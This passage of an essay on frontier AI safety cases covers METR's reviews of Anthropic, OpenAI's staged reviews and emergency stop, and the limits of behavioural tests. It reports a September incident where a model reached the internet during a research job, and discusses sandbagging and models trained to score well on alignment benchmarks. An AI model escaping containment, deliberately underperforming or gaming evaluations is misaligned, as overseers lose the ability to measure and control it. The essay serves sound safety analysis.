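METR had been more critical of the February report. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had much better access for the August report. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers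 have to rely on METR's judgement without being able to check it.

### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's progress from training to public release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. If the evidence does not meet the company's standard, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the document in detail.

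日本時事新聞 describes the requirement as concerning the quality of the evidence and involving no probability. The most important evidence changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use the model for everyday work, tests of its alignment count for more. Before release, OpenAI adds further tests, including some by outside parties for its most capable models.

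An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. So the company writes the case, sets the standard and decides whether the case meets it, whereas an aircraft manufacturer would need a regulator's approval.

Some of OpenAI's claims about its safeguards are much easier to assess than claims about a model's intentions. For example, OpenAI states that a central system stops the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of being instructed to. Engineers could test this claim as they would test any other emergency stop, with repeated drills under realistic conditions.

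The 35 seconds exclude the time taken to notice a problem. In an incident in September, monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a model had reached the internet, but staff stopped the job only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops such jobs automatically. A safety claim would have to cover the whole interval, as Pai's calculation for the taxiing aircraft covered both the pilot's reaction and the braking.

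### How far behavioural tests can go

Barrett and colleagues argue that behavioral tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves provide enough assurance for a high-criticality deployment. The tests show what the model did on certain tasks, while the safety claim is about what it is unable to do. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software, which has far narrower uses than a general-purpose model.

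Nobody knows how a model will be used, so testers cannot sample its future uses in proportion to how often they will occur. A model might also deliberately perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers fault DeepMind for offering no proof that this had not happened. Proof may be too much to ask, but possible sandbagging casts doubt on every test result, and running more tests of the same kind does not reduce that doubt. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the related problem that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

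Companies still have to decide what to do with their models, and some behavioural evidence is better than the rest. Imperfect tests matter less if a model fails at tasks much easier than anything a catastrophe would require. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic largely because of such limits. Graded judgement can capture these differences in the strength of evidence. In the DeepMind review, the difference between "moderate" and "weak" showed readers where the argument was thin, which a single percentage would have hidden.

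But this kind of evidence gets weaker as models improve. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have already saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to show how much further the models could go. DeepMind also had good reason to keep improving the abilities that the case said Gemini lacked, because planning and awareness of context make a model more useful. An inability argument therefore becomes less convincing as the risk grows, until it no longer works.

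The reviewers are right about high-criticality claims, provided one keeps their qualification that tests alone are insufficient. Aviation supplements test results with analysis, independent checks and evidence about how the developers worked, and Barrett and colleagues want AI companies to do the same. It is uncertain how much this would help. A good record on earlier projects is weak evidence even for ordinary software, and a new frontier model may differ from its predecessors more than one aircraft program does from another.

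Cotra doubts that outside auditors can verify much yet, because companies do not make standardized claims that evidence could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra also argues that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Published evidence would at least let outsiders dispute a grade.

Companies could also set the required grade in advance. For example, OpenAI might require strong confirmation that its safeguards work in real use before it releases a model at the Critical threshold, and moderate confirmation at High. DeepMind's weak grades for the broad claims would clearly have fallen short under such a rule. Without one, DeepMind could reasonably decide that the same test results the reviewers saw were good enough.
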